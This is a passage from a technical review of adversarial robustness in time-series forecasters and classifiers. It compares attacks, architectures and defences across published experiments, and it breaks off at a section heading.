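If $A$ or $\bar{A}$ has an eigenvalue above 1 in absolute value, the open loop is unstable, and the bound can grow exponentially with the length of the window. If $\bar{A} + \bar{B}\bar{K}$ has such an eigenvalue, the closed loop is unstable, and the bound can grow exponentially with the horizon. Temporary growth is still possible when both loops are stable, because an encoder and a decoder with one unit each and a factor of 0.9 form the same chain as the two linear units in the section on amplification.

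The third factor is the number of entries in the decoder's state, $n_d$. A separate upper bound contains $\sqrt{n_d}$, so increasing $n_d$ from 2 to 6 could raise the bound by 73% if the other terms stayed the same. In a small experiment with a noisy sine wave, the measured error rose from 4.04 to 4.11, an increase of less than 2%. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that the bound is loose.

The tests of the other two factors, window length and horizon, are also weaker than they look. Error rose with both. But in the models with different window lengths, the encoder's largest eigenvalue was between 0.87 and 0.93, so the encoder was stable and cannot have caused exponential growth. In the models with different horizons, the closed-loop value was almost exactly 1, as it should be for a sine wave that neither grows nor fades. In those models, the total error would rise with the number of forecast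 steps even if the error at each step did not. The formula is a sound account of where growth can come from, but these experiments do not show that instability caused the increase in error.

### An attacker limited by an alarm

Anand and Pappas also replaced the usual budget, letting the attacker change the series by any amount that does not set off an alarm. The alarm's threshold balances catching attacks against avoiding false alarms. One alarm uses a convolutional network that compresses and reconstructs the series, and sounds when the reconstruction is poor. The other measures the Euclidean distance between forecasts and recorded values.

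Without a size limit, an attacker can use perturbations that keep growing. Suppose the encoder passes on only $x_t - 1.39\,x_{t-1}$. A perturbation that grows by 39% a step changes what the encoder passes on at the first step, but the subtraction cancels it at every later step of the attack. When the attack stops, the encoder still subtracts 1.39 times the last and largest perturbation, with no new perturbation to offset it, and the forecast goes wrong. One encoder trained on the sine wave had this kind of weakness, with the same factor of 1.39.

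The main experiment forecast one client's electricity use 12 hours ahead from the past 84 hours. The attack took gradient steps until the next one would have triggered the alarm. With the second alarm, this stopping rule almost determines the result in advance, because a threshold of 400 on the size of the forecast error over 12 hours limits the mean absolute error to 115. The attack reached 108.

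Anand and Pappas report that adversarial training against the alarm-limited attacker cut error by up to 10%. This compares two kinds of adversarial training. Per unit of perturbation, the mean absolute error was 0.35 after training against the reconstruction alarm and 0.39 after training on perturbations of limited size. The total error was higher in the first case, 225 against 154, because the attacker's perturbations were also larger. Tests on three other datasets, with the reconstruction alarm, compare the models before and after training:

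| Dataset | Before: clean error → under attack | After: clean error → under attack |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 → 0.0692 | 0.0127 → 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 → 12.06 | 7.35 → 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 → 380.3 | 366.1 → 367.2 |

On traffic, the training made the attack less damaging. On river flow, error under attack fell because the model became more accurate in general, even though the error the attack added almost doubled, from 1.44 to 2.75.

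Their last attack multiplies the whole window by a constant, without using gradients or access to the model. If the forecaster is roughly linear, the forecast scales by the same constant, and the attacker can choose a constant that keeps the error just below the alarm threshold. Anand and Pappas report at least 33% more error than PGD with a small step size. Error was 40% higher on river flow, 2.4 times as high on births and 3.8 times as high on traffic.

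PGD was a weak baseline in this comparison. On the births data, it raised the error only from 379.1 to 379.5. In the electricity experiment, the scaling attack did about as well as PGD with a moderate step size. The calculation also uses the true future values, although an attacker might be able to estimate them for a regular series. Multiplying the input window by a constant would mislead any forecaster whose output scales with its input, including a plain linear regression, so the attack's success is little evidence about recurrence.

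### One reading in many windows

Most of these experiments let the attacker perturb each window separately. But an attacker who alters the record itself has only one perturbation per value, and if the forecaster reads 96 values at a time, that perturbation has to work in 96 overlapping windows.

How much overlapping windows weaken an attack depends on the attacker's goal. Take a forecaster that continues the latest trend, $\hat{x}_{t+1} = 2x_t - x_{t-1}$. In a single window, raising the last value by $\epsilon$ and lowering the one before it by $\epsilon$ raises the forecast by $3\epsilon$. In the next window, the raised value is second to last, so it lowers the forecast. If each value has a single perturbation $p_t$ of size at most $\epsilon$, the forecast shifts by $2p_t - p_{t-1}$, and the average shift over a long series cannot exceed $\epsilon$. An attacker who wants every forecast too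 high therefore loses two thirds of the single-window effect. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the forecasts can alternate the signs of the perturbations, which shifts every forecast by $3\epsilon$, alternately up and down.

Su and colleagues look for the best shared perturbation by adding up, for each value, the gradients from all the windows that contain it. They take ten steps in the direction of the sign of this total, with momentum from earlier steps, and allow each value to change by up to 10%. They tested four forecasters, each with a different architecture, that read 96 values and predict the next 96. The table gives the average rise in mean squared error over the four:

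| Attack | Transformer data | Electricity use | Road traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients added across windows | 10.9% | 25.7% | 9.5% |
| FGSM, one window's perturbation chosen at random | 6.1% | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| PGD, one window's perturbation chosen at random | 4.6% | 5.4% | 1.9% |

(The transformers in the first column are electrical equipment.) Choosing at random among conflicting perturbations loses much of an attack's effect. On road traffic, it left the recurrent model slightly more accurate under PGD than without an attack. PGD was also limited because its ten steps add up to exactly the perturbation budget, so a value that starts at a random point on the wrong side of its original value cannot reach the limit on the other side.

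The remaining damage is moderate for changes of up to 10%, though it ranged from 4.0% to 55.6% across individual models and datasets. When Su and colleagues computed the shared perturbations on one model and applied them to the other three, error rose by an average of 6.5%, 8.0% and 2.1%.

Their attacker still uses future values. The windows that contain a given value extend up to 95 steps past it, and the outcomes used to measure their forecast errors extend up to 191 steps past it. This assumption fits someone who tampers with an archive before a model reads it. On a live stream, the attacker would have to change the value before any of those later readings existed.

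### Attacking before the future arrives

The simplest live attack changes one new reading. Yoon and colleagues multiplied the newest value by a factor between 0.1 and 10, and compared DeepAR's later forecasts with those it had made before the reading arrived. The forecasts stayed consistent when the factor was near 1 and changed more as the factor moved further from 1. Such large changes to a reading are easy to notice, and the test used no gradients, but it shows that one bad reading can affect the rest of the forecast horizon.

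Deka and colleagues designed their 2020 attack for live signals. At each step, it uses only the current input and hidden state to choose the small change that pushes the state furthest towards the wrong answer. It changes each value only once, when the value arrives, so a network that reads the stream continuously never receives two versions of the same reading. A forecaster that restarts on every window has no single current state for the attack to use.

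Choosing each push for its immediate effect can weaken an attack. In the one-unit model $h_t = w\,h_{t-1} + x_t$ with $w = -0.9$, the effect of each push changes sign at every step, so constant upward pushes of 0.1 mostly cancel and shift the state by about 0.05 after 50 steps. An attacker who plans for the final step can shift it by 1.0 with pushes of the same size. With $w = 0.9$, constant pushes are the best choice.

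In practice the attack lost little in the one case where Deka and colleagues compared it with a planned solution. A small GRU had to tell sine waves apart by their period. The step-by-step perturbation changed sign at about the same times as one that an optimal-control program computed from the whole series, and both flipped the label with more than 94% confidence. Larger tests also did substantial damage:

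- A simple recurrent network that read handwritten digits one row at a time fell from 96% accuracy to 61% with changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, and to 30% with changes of up to 0.1.
- A GRU that recognised activities from motion sensors misclassified 85% to 100% of the attacked series for five activities, but only 21% for lying down.

All of these networks were classifiers. An attacker only has to move an input across a decision boundary once to get a wrong label, but a forecaster on a live stream predicts a new number at every step, and the attacker has to make each one wrong.

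*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) attacks a live forecaster, a convolutional network that predicts household electricity use one step ahead from recent readings and gives a range for each prediction. The attacker perturbs fewer than 10% of steps, choosing those where the range is unusually wide compared with recent ones, and computes the perturbation with FGSM or a many-step method. On the attacked steps, the error was up to 2.42 times that of a baseline that attacked at a similar rate but ignored the ranges.

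Much of that gap probably comes from the choice of time steps rather than the perturbations. A wide range means that the model is uncertain, although *INTARG* describes it as a sign of high confidence, so the attacker chose steps where the forecast was likely to be poor anyway. There are no clean errors for those steps, but on one of the two datasets, tripling the budget from 0.05 to 0.15 raised the error of the selective FGSM attack only from 0.230 to 0.257, while the baseline's rose from 0.098 to 0.161. Extending both trends back to a budget of zero gives errors of roughly 0.22 and 0.07, so the selected steps may have been about three times as hard to predict even without an attack.

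## Are recurrent and convolutional models more vulnerable than others?

A model can look fragile for reasons unrelated to its architecture, just as an attack can look effective because it picks time steps that are hard to predict anyway. Most experiments on time series attack one model or one family of models, so they cannot show whether recurrence or convolution itself makes a model more vulnerable. Answering that question requires comparing architectures, and few published comparisons are fair.

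### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of the models' vulnerability has to use the same data, prepared in the same way. Fink and colleagues found that leaving out the real preprocessing made the CERN classifier look far less robust than it was.

The perturbation budget also has to be the same. Kroll (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification*, complained that earlier studies used budgets from 0.05 to 0.3, and that some limited the perturbation's Euclidean size instead of the change at each step.

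Similar accuracy on clean data matters because clean accuracy affects every measure of damage. In *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models through Adversarial Attack* (Galib and Bashyal, 2023), FGSM raised an LSTM's error in forecasting hourly temperature from 0.03 to 0.09 and a GRU's from 0.01 to 0.09. The GRU's error grew ninefold and the LSTM's threefold, but the two models were equally inaccurate under attack.

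Finally, the attack has to be strong enough for each model. Any perturbation within the budget is one that an attacker could use, so

$$\text{damage found by an attack} \;\le\; \max_{|\delta_t| \le \epsilon} \big[ L(x+\delta) - L(x) \big].$$

A weak attack can only make a model look too robust, so the fairest comparison is to run several attacks on each model and report its worst result. It also helps to check that giving the attack more computation would not change that result. *AERIAL* (2026), which tests classifiers of brain recordings, found the same accuracy of 37.36% under PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps.

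Su and colleagues found the opposite with SegRNN, a recurrent forecaster. On road traffic data, PGD and four attacks designed for forecasting all failed to raise its error when they were limited to a single perturbation per reading. An attack that added up gradients across windows raised it significantly. A comparison that relied on any one of the five failed attacks would have made SegRNN look immune.

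### Seven networks on six datasets

Galib and Bashyal made one of the broadest comparisons. They trained an LSTM, a stacked LSTM with more than one layer, a GRU, a simple recurrent network, a convolutional network and two hybrids, CNN-LSTM and ConvLSTM. In five of the six tasks, the model predicts the 24th value of a series from the previous 23. In the sixth, Eye State, it predicts whether a person's eyes are open from a 117-second brain recording. They concluded that every model is vulnerable and that the GRU and the simple recurrent network seem more vulnerable than the rest.

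The table gives their FGSM results for Eye State and for regional power consumption, where the error is the root mean squared error.

| Model | Eye State accuracy, before → after | Power error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 82% → 59% | 0.03 → 0.26 |
| Stacked LSTM | 82% → 62% | 0.03 → 0.22 |
| GRU | 81% → 59% | 0.02 → 0.28 |
| Simple recurrent network | 75% → 65% | 0.02 → 0.27 |
| Convolutional network | 77% → 66% | 0.02 → 0.24 |
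| CNN-LSTM | 76% → 54% | 0.03 → 0.24 |
| ConvLSTM | 79% → 61% | 0.02 → 0.28 |

The claim about the simple recurrent network does not hold on Eye State, where the network lost 10 percentage points of accuracy, the least of the seven models. It also lost the least under BIM and PGD. It had the lowest accuracy before the attacks, so it had fewer correct answers to lose, but it still ended with higher accuracy than the LSTM and the GRU. The LSTM lost the most under FGSM, and ConvLSTM lost the most under PGD.

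The forecasting results support the claim about the GRU somewhat better. Under FGSM, the GRU's error rose the most, or tied for the most, on four of the five tasks. But the rise is hard to attribute to recurrence. On hurricane wind speeds, the GRU's error rose by 0.20, the convolutional network's by 0.18 and the LSTM's by only 0.09, even though the LSTM is also a gated recurrent network.

The results may also contain a mistake. Each of four models (the GRU, the simple recurrent network, the convolutional network and CNN-LSTM) has the same errors on the temperature data as on the wind speed data, both before the attack and under all three attacks. These sixteen matches look like a copying error, and they affect two of the four datasets that favour the claim.

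The attack settings are a bigger problem. Galib and Bashyal tuned the budget (0.1 to 0.3) and step size (0.1 to 0.2) separately for each attack and model. A model attacked with a budget of 0.3 will look more vulnerable than one attacked with 0.1.

FGSM also did more damage than both many-step attacks, which suggests that those attacks were poorly set up. On power consumption, FGSM raised the GRU's error to 0.28, while BIM raised it only to 0.09. With steps of at least 0.1, BIM would reach the FGSM perturbation within three steps if the gradient kept its signs. If BIM had a third of FGSM's perturbation budget, that alone would explain most of the gap in a nearly linear model. Under BIM, the seven errors all lie between 0.08 and 0.10, which is too close to rank the models clearly.

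A useful baseline is a forecaster with no memory, filters or pooling that simply repeats the latest value. An attacker can shift its forecast by exactly $\epsilon$ away from the true outcome, so its error under attack is at least $\epsilon$, which is 0.1 with the smallest budget. On temperature, none of the seven networks had an error above 0.10 under any attack. If the budget and the errors are in the same scaled units, as seems likely, these networks were no more vulnerable than the baseline. Their errors of 0.22 to 0.28 on power consumption would be unremarkable at a budget of 0.3, but at 0.1 they would mean that the networks amplified the perturbation.

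### Three forecasters with one budget

Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and a GRU, each with three hidden layers, on two tasks, predicting a household's power use from 14 hours of measurements and predicting Google's opening share price from the previous 60 days. They attacked every model with the same budget of 0.2, and BIM took 200 steps of 0.001. The table shows how much each attack raised the root mean squared error.

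| Model | Power, FGSM | Power, BIM | Share price, FGSM | Share price, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 19.9% | 25.9% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| LSTM | 12.3% | 22.9% | 12.9% | 27.2% |
| GRU | 11.0% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 28.9% |

The convolutional network's error rose by the largest percentage in every column. The LSTM was the most accurate model on clean power-use data and the GRU on clean share prices, so an unusually low clean error did not inflate the convolutional network's percentages.

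These increases look much smaller than those in Galib and Bashyal, whose FGSM attack multiplied some models' errors by more than ten. A single household's power use is probably much harder to predict than a whole region's, so the same absolute increase in error is a smaller percentage of the original error. We can learn very little about which architecture is weaker by comparing percentages from different datasets.

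Part of the convolutional network's apparent weakness comes from the choice of attack. On power use, its error rose 1.8 times as much as the GRU's under FGSM but only 1.2 times as much under BIM. The transfer results also suggest this. On share prices, FGSM perturbations computed on the convolutional network raised the LSTM's error by 16.9% and the GRU's by 16.2%, while perturbations computed from each model's own gradients raised them by only 12.9% and 13.1%.

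That pattern is a warning sign of masked gradients, but it disappeared under BIM, where the recurrent models' own gradients did more damage than gradients taken from another model. The single-step attack therefore understated how vulnerable the LSTM and the GRU were. BIM may still understate it a little, because its 200 steps of 0.001 add up to exactly the perturbation budget. When the models are compared by their worst results, the convolutional network still does worst on both tasks, by 3 percentage points on power use and about 6 on share prices.

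### An LSTM, a convolutional network and a transformer

A 2026 experiment also includes a transformer. In tests by Baronov and colleagues, FGSM made ResCNN look robust, and the ten-step attack made the LSTM look robust on one dataset. The figures avoid both mistakes by using the most successful of their four attacks on each model, two of which use a trained generator. They show the share of predictions that changed.

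| Dataset | LSTM | PatchTST (transformer) | ResCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | 67% | 67% | 89% |
| GunPoint | 82% | 97% | 99% |
| Strawberry | 87% | 95% | 97% |

ResCNN was the easiest to fool on all three datasets, and the LSTM was the hardest or tied for the hardest. The averages are 79% for the LSTM, 86% for the transformer and 95% for ResCNN. This agrees with Mode and Hoque, and it counts against the idea that recurrence makes a network unusually fragile.

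I would not put much weight on the exact order, though.

The datasets are small and have only two classes. With budgets of 0.3 to 0.4, nearly every attack succeeds, so success rates can differ little between models. The LSTM's ranking also depends on whether anyone has yet found the best attack against it.

### Pretrained transformers

Transformers also differ greatly from one another. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* tests six large forecasting models that were pretrained on data from many fields and used without further training. It runs PGD, a gradient attack, for 300 steps against each of four models. The other two, Chronos and TabPFN-TS, convert their inputs into discrete categories, which blocks ordinary gradients. The paper also tests all six with SimBA, a black-box attack that tries one direction at a time and keeps any change that strengthens the attack.

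The table gives the relative rise in error across eight datasets, averaged over 16 combinations of budget and share of time steps changed. A value of 1 means the error doubled.

| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.6 to 48.8 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | not tested | 0.05 to 1.11 |
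| TabPFN-TS | not tested | 0.52 to 2.50 |

Clean accuracy does not explain the gap between TimesFM and the others. On electricity use, the four models that could be attacked with PGD had almost the same clean error, 0.27 or 0.28 times the average magnitude of the series. PGD raised TimesFM's error by a factor of 28 and the other three models' errors by 18% to 31%. SimBA also affected TimesFM the most on all eight datasets.

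Feeding predictions back as inputs does not explain it either, because TimeMoE does that too. But TimeMoE's low figures under PGD are misleading. SimBA did more damage to it than PGD on every dataset, and on weather data the rise was 0.41 under SimBA and 0.04 under PGD. TimeMoE sends each input through a few of its many sub-networks, and switching between them may disrupt the gradient that PGD relies on. TimeMoE is the most robust of the four models on five datasets under PGD alone, but on only one when each model is judged by the worse of its two results.

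Black-box results can also understate vulnerability. On electricity use, the black-box attack SimBA raised TimesFM's error by a factor of about 2.5, less than a tenth of what the gradient-based attack PGD achieved. Chronos and TabPFN-TS faced only black-box attacks, so they could be far more vulnerable than they appear. An attacker with their weights could try computing gradients as if converting the input to categories left it unchanged.

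The budgets are comparable between models but not between datasets, because the study multiplies $\epsilon$ by the variance of the input, which depends on the unit of measurement. If readings have a standard deviation of 10, a budget of one variance is 100, or ten standard deviations. In units ten times as large, the same readings have a standard deviation of 1, and a budget of one variance is only one standard deviation.

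In the study, the 25 input values with the largest gradients in each window clustered near the end, next to the forecast. None of the models tested carries a hidden state from step to step, so a recurrent network's extra sensitivity to recent values need not come from fading memory. Recent values are usually the most informative, and any good forecaster should respond to them.

Lengthening the window from 128 to 512 values also raised the error under attack more than sevenfold when PGD could change half of the values, although clean accuracy improved. The number of values the attacker could change rose from 64 to 256. That increase would quadruple the damage to a linear model whose weights kept their size, and double it for one that followed the square-root law. The pretrained weights were frozen, so they did not shrink as the window grew. This is good evidence that length matters even without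 recurrence, though the error rose more than either rule predicts.

### State space models

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested five state space models, which are close relatives of recurrent networks, on images read as sequences of pixels. S4, DSS and S5 use the same update matrices at every step. Mega adds attention, which transformers use to compare all positions with one another, and Mamba computes parts of its update from the current input.

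Without adversarial training, none of the five models had any real robustness. On handwritten digits, Mamba seemed more robust under ten-step PGD, with 19% accuracy at the end of training compared with 0.4% to 8% for the others, but AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of all five to zero.

After adversarial training with PGD on the digits, S4 had 99.9% accuracy under PGD, 50.1% on clean images and 0% under AutoAttack. It had probably learned to use the PGD perturbation as a clue, since it classified PGD-attacked digits more accurately than clean ones.

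Adversarial training worked better on small colour photographs, but the models' ranking depended on the attack and the training method. The table shows each model's accuracy at its best checkpoint after PGD training and after TRADES.

| Model | PGD training, tested with PGD | PGD training, tested with AutoAttack | TRADES, tested with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 36.2% | 30.9% | 30.6% |
| DSS | 37.3% | 31.7% | 32.6% |
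| S5 | 31.5% | 28.9% | 26.6% |
| Mega | 40.5% | 25.8% | 37.5% |
| Mamba | 36.0% | 33.1% | 29.9% |

Qi and colleagues' conclusion that attention helps most holds for TRADES training, but after PGD training the attention-based Mega was the least accurate of the five models under AutoAttack.

They also derived limits on how far a perturbation can move the output. For a model with fixed matrices and a sequence of length $L$, these are

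$$\mu^2 c_1 \sum_{j=1}^{L} |\lambda_{\min}|^{j-1} (\bar{C}\bar{B})^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert y'-y\rVert^2 \;\le\; c_2 M \sum_{j=1}^{L} |\lambda_{\max}|^{j-1} (\bar{C}\bar{B})^2.$$

$\mu$ is the average of the perturbation, $M$ limits its mean square, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants, and $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the state update in absolute value. $\bar{B}$ maps the input into the state, and $\bar{C}$ maps the state to the output. Because the lower limit rises with $L$, Qi and colleagues argued that errors inevitably accumulate and that adversarial training can do little about it.

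The formula supports a weaker conclusion. When the eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value, both sums level off as the sequence gets longer. If the perturbation averages zero, as a balanced sawtooth does, the lower limit is zero.

For Mamba they warned of an "explosion" of errors. Mamba chooses a step size $\Delta$ from each input, and for a single state the input weight is

$$\bar{B} = \frac{e^{a\Delta}-1}{a\Delta}\,\Delta\, b.$$

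$\bar{B}$ approaches zero as $\Delta$ approaches zero. They argued that it becomes infinite because its formula divides by $a\Delta$, but the numerator shrinks at the same rate, so the fraction approaches 1, and it is then multiplied by $\Delta b$, which approaches zero. With $a = -1$, $b = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, $\bar{B}$ is about 0.00995. Small step sizes therefore cannot cause an explosion, apart from possible rounding errors. Mamba still differs from the other models because an attacker who changes its input also changes how strongly it responds to that input, so the weights alone set no fixed limit on the error.

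Qi and colleagues did find that, after TRADES training, the gap between clean and attacked features grew more than 40-fold across Mamba's state space component, far more than in the other models. Later layers reduced the gap, and Mamba's final accuracy was close to S4's and higher than S5's. Anand and Pappas repeated the warning about Mamba in 2026, but they derived bounds for a forecaster with fixed matrices, so their bounds do not test that warning. Qi and colleagues included no LSTM or ordinary convolutional network, so their results cannot show whether state space models are more or less vulnerable than either.

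### Encoders trained without labels

Kroll's experiments suggest that convolutional networks trained in different ways are not equally fragile, so convolution is probably not the main source of weakness. He tested three encoders, two of them convolutional (TS2Vec and TS-TCC), on 128 UCR datasets with a budget of 0.1. The encoders learn to summarise a series without class labels, and a support vector machine, a standard non-neural classifier, then assigns the class. The table gives the average loss of accuracy as a share of clean accuracy.

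| Attack | Series2Vec | TS2Vec | TS-TCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10.8% | 7.4% | 12.0% |
| BIM | 21.3% | 7.4% | 8.6% |
| PGD | 27.7% | 7.3% | 20.1% |
| PGD transferred from another trained encoder (strongest case) | 14.9% | 8.0% | 20.7% |
| One perturbation for all series, found without gradients | 29.1% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

Under BIM, TS2Vec lost an average of 5.7 percentage points, while the ResNets of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues lost 57 points with the same budget on 85 datasets from the same archive. TS2Vec is also a convolutional network with residual connections, so the way it learned its features may matter more than the convolutions. Kroll attributes the smaller loss to TS2Vec's training, which teaches the encoder to give the same time step a similar description in differently cropped and masked copies of a series.

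A weak attack could explain part of the difference. Against TS2Vec, ten or more small steps did no more damage than one large step, and perturbations computed on TS-TCC did slightly more damage than those computed from TS2Vec's own gradients. The support vector machine may also weaken the attack, because a gradient that covers only the encoder need not point towards the boundary that decides the label. However, the gradient-free search did no better against TS2Vec, although it was the most damaging attack on Series2Vec.

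The evidence for gradient masking is stronger with TS-TCC, where PGD did more than twice as much damage as BIM, although the two attacks differ mainly in PGD's random start. Kroll suspected masked gradients there too. Clean accuracy also differed significantly between the encoders, and he acknowledged that measuring accuracy losses relative to clean accuracy only partly corrects for this difference.

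### Methods without neural networks

Evidence on non-neural classifiers is thin. Galib and Bashyal describe a 2020 study in which Harford and colleagues attacked a fully convolutional network and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives a series the label of the most similar training series after stretching both in time to match. Trained generators produced the perturbations, and both classifiers were vulnerable on all 18 datasets. It is still an open question whether the nearest-neighbour classifier would lose more or less accuracy than an LSTM or a convolutional network under equally strong attacks with the same perturbation budget.

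## What happens when the suspected causes are removed

Many defences change a property that researchers have blamed for the attacks' success, so they can also test the explanations. If growth in the hidden state causes the damage, recurrent networks whose states contract should resist attack. If large input gradients cause it, whatever their origin, penalising them during training should help both recurrent and convolutional networks. These tests rarely isolate one cause, because most defences also change a model's accuracy, its memory or the reliability of its gradients.

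### Recurrent networks that contract

A simple recurrent network with tanh activation contracts at every step if the largest singular value of its recurrent matrix $U$ is below 1.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, trained 100 such networks to predict the water levels in three connected tanks, with a penalty that kept this singular value below 1. They then used gradient ascent to find the pair of inputs with the largest ratio of output difference to input difference. In the worst pair of 100-step series, the inputs were identical until near the end. The largest ratio levelled off after about ten steps, so a longer history hardly helped the attacker. A contracting network should behave this way, but the experiment included no unconstrained networks for comparison, so it does not show how much the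 constraint helped.

Erichson, Azencot and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the hidden state with a differential equation that adds a linear term to the usual update:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = A h + \tanh(U h + W x + b).$$

Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two states that receive the same input, and let $A^{\mathrm{sym}} = (A + A^\top)/2$ have only negative eigenvalues. Then

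$$\frac{d}{dt}\lVert\Delta\rVert \;\le\; \big(\sigma_{\max}(U) - \sigma_{\min}(A^{\mathrm{sym}})\big)\,\lVert\Delta\rVert,$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest singular values. The difference shrinks whenever $\sigma_{\min}(A^{\mathrm{sym}}) > \sigma_{\max}(U)$, which means that the linear term pulls states together faster than the nonlinear term can push them apart. The actual network advances in discrete steps, and small enough steps preserve this property. Training can still move the weights out of the stable region, although Erichson and colleagues found that they often stayed inside it.

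The table gives the accuracy of three networks under DeepFool, an attack that searches for a small perturbation that changes the label. Each network reads a handwritten digit as 98 steps of eight pixels.

| Network | PGD | DeepFool, Euclidean size | DeepFool, largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No linear term | 88.5% | 69.6% | 44.5% |
| Antisymmetric recurrent matrix | 84.7% | 83.4% | 44.3% |
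| Lipschitz network | 93.0% | 89.2% | 54.1% |

The Lipschitz network did best in every column, but this only modestly supports the amplification argument. The antisymmetric network is also designed to be stable, yet it did worst in two of the three columns. PGD took only seven steps of 0.01, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.07 from its starting point. The comparison also didn't include an LSTM.

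### Noise in the hidden state

A better-controlled experiment keeps the Lipschitz network's design and changes only its training. Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks*, add random noise to the hidden state at every training step and switch it off afterwards. For small noise with standard deviation $s$, this has nearly the same average effect as adding a penalty to the loss. With small time steps, the main part of the penalty is proportional to

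$$\frac{s^2}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{tr}\big(P_t^\top H P_t\big), \qquad P_t = J_T\,J_{T-1}\cdots J_{t+1},$$

where $H$ measures the curvature of the loss with respect to the final state. $P_t$ is the same product of state Jacobians that carries an attacker's perturbation from step $t$ to the end of the series.

In the one-unit model $h_t = w\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, the penalty is proportional to $\sum_k w^{2k}$. Over 50 steps, this sum is 5.3 for $w = 0.9$, 50 for $w = 1$ and about 66,000 for $w = 1.1$, so training with noise strongly discourages growth.

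Lim and colleagues tested the networks with FGSM on digits read one pixel at a time, which takes 784 steps:

| Budget | Lipschitz network | With weaker noise in training | With stronger noise in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| 0.05 | 85.7% | 94.3% | 95.5% |
| 0.10 | 58.9% | 79.6% | 86.8% |
| 0.15 | 37.1% | 58.3% | 70.6% |

An FGSM test alone cannot rule out gradient masking. But training with the stronger noise also raised accuracy on digits with heavy random noise from 47.1% to 73.5%. The random-noise test uses no gradients, so at least some of the added robustness is real. On heartbeat recordings of 140 steps, training with noise raised accuracy under heavy random noise from 88.9% to 92.6%.

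These results support the view that the product of state Jacobians matters in recurrent networks, but they do not isolate its effect, because the penalty also contains $H$. A network can lower $H$ by separating the classes more widely in its final state, which would make it harder to attack even if disturbances travelled through it as before.

### Robustness against memory

A network that damps disturbances also damps the signal. If it contracts by a factor of 0.9 at every step, it retains $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, of a signal after 50 steps. The last column below gives the largest total effect an attacker can build up over those 50 steps, as a multiple of the effect of one step's perturbation.

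| Factor per step | Signal left after 50 steps | Accumulated perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.001% | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 61% | 39 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 49 |

Erichson and colleagues chose a design whose states decay slowly or not at all. Their network reached 99.4% accuracy on digits read one pixel at a time. The centre of the image comes about 392 steps before the end, so if each step multiplied a signal by 0.9, a signal from there would shrink to about $10^{-18}$ of its original size. The network therefore cannot contract that fast in every direction. Avoiding growth may have made it more robust, but it can still accumulate small perturbations, which is consistent with its accuracy falling to 58.9% at a perturbation budget of 0.1.

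Lim and colleagues proved that the predicted label cannot change within a certain distance of a training series, and that smaller products of state Jacobians increase this guaranteed distance. The trade-off is the same, because products that are too small make the training gradients vanish, and the network may fail to learn.

A network can partly escape this trade-off by storing a coarse fact in one of several stable states, as the one-unit LSTM did. A network that contracts everywhere cannot do this, because any two of its states must converge under the same input. A network that contracts only around each stable state would preserve this kind of memory but remain vulnerable near the boundaries between those states.

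### Penalising the input gradient

A gradient penalty acts on the input gradient directly, whatever the architecture. Training minimises

$$L(x,y) + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} |g_t|.$$

One-step adversarial training has almost the same effect as penalizing the gradient. By the first-order rule, FGSM raises the loss by about $\epsilon \sum_t |g_t|$, so training on the perturbed input is equivalent to a penalty with $\lambda = \epsilon$, as long as the loss is nearly linear within the budget. If the budget limits the Euclidean size of the perturbation instead, the matching penalty is the Euclidean length of the gradient.

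Two forecasters show what such a penalty can remove. Both continue any straight line exactly:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = 2x_t - x_{t-1}, \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t - 0.1\,x_{t-10}.$$

An attacker can shift the first forecast by $3\epsilon$ and the second by only $1.2\epsilon$. Ordinary training on straight lines alone does not favor the second forecaster, but adding a penalty on the forecast's gradient does. However, the second forecaster reacts more slowly when the trend changes.

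A forecaster that continues every constant series correctly must raise its forecast by $\epsilon$ when all its inputs rise by $\epsilon$. This part of the vulnerability comes from the task, so no penalty can bring the shift in the forecast below $\epsilon$ without making the forecaster less accurate.

Training can also lower the gradient penalty without making the classifier more robust. Suppose a two-class model has a score of 2 in favour of the correct class, and training multiplies all its scores by five, raising this one to 10. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks about 500-fold, but the predicted label for every input stays the same, so any perturbation that flipped the label before still flips it. Penalising the gradient of the score, with its overall scale held fixed, would prevent this.

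Even a successful gradient penalty would be a weak test of the explanations. It would confirm that large gradients make attacks effective, which is almost true by definition, but it would not show whether recurrence, length or pooling made the gradients large. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that strong regularisation removed the effect of image size. That result is more informative because regularisation changed only the weights, not the number of inputs.

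### Adversarial training of forecasters

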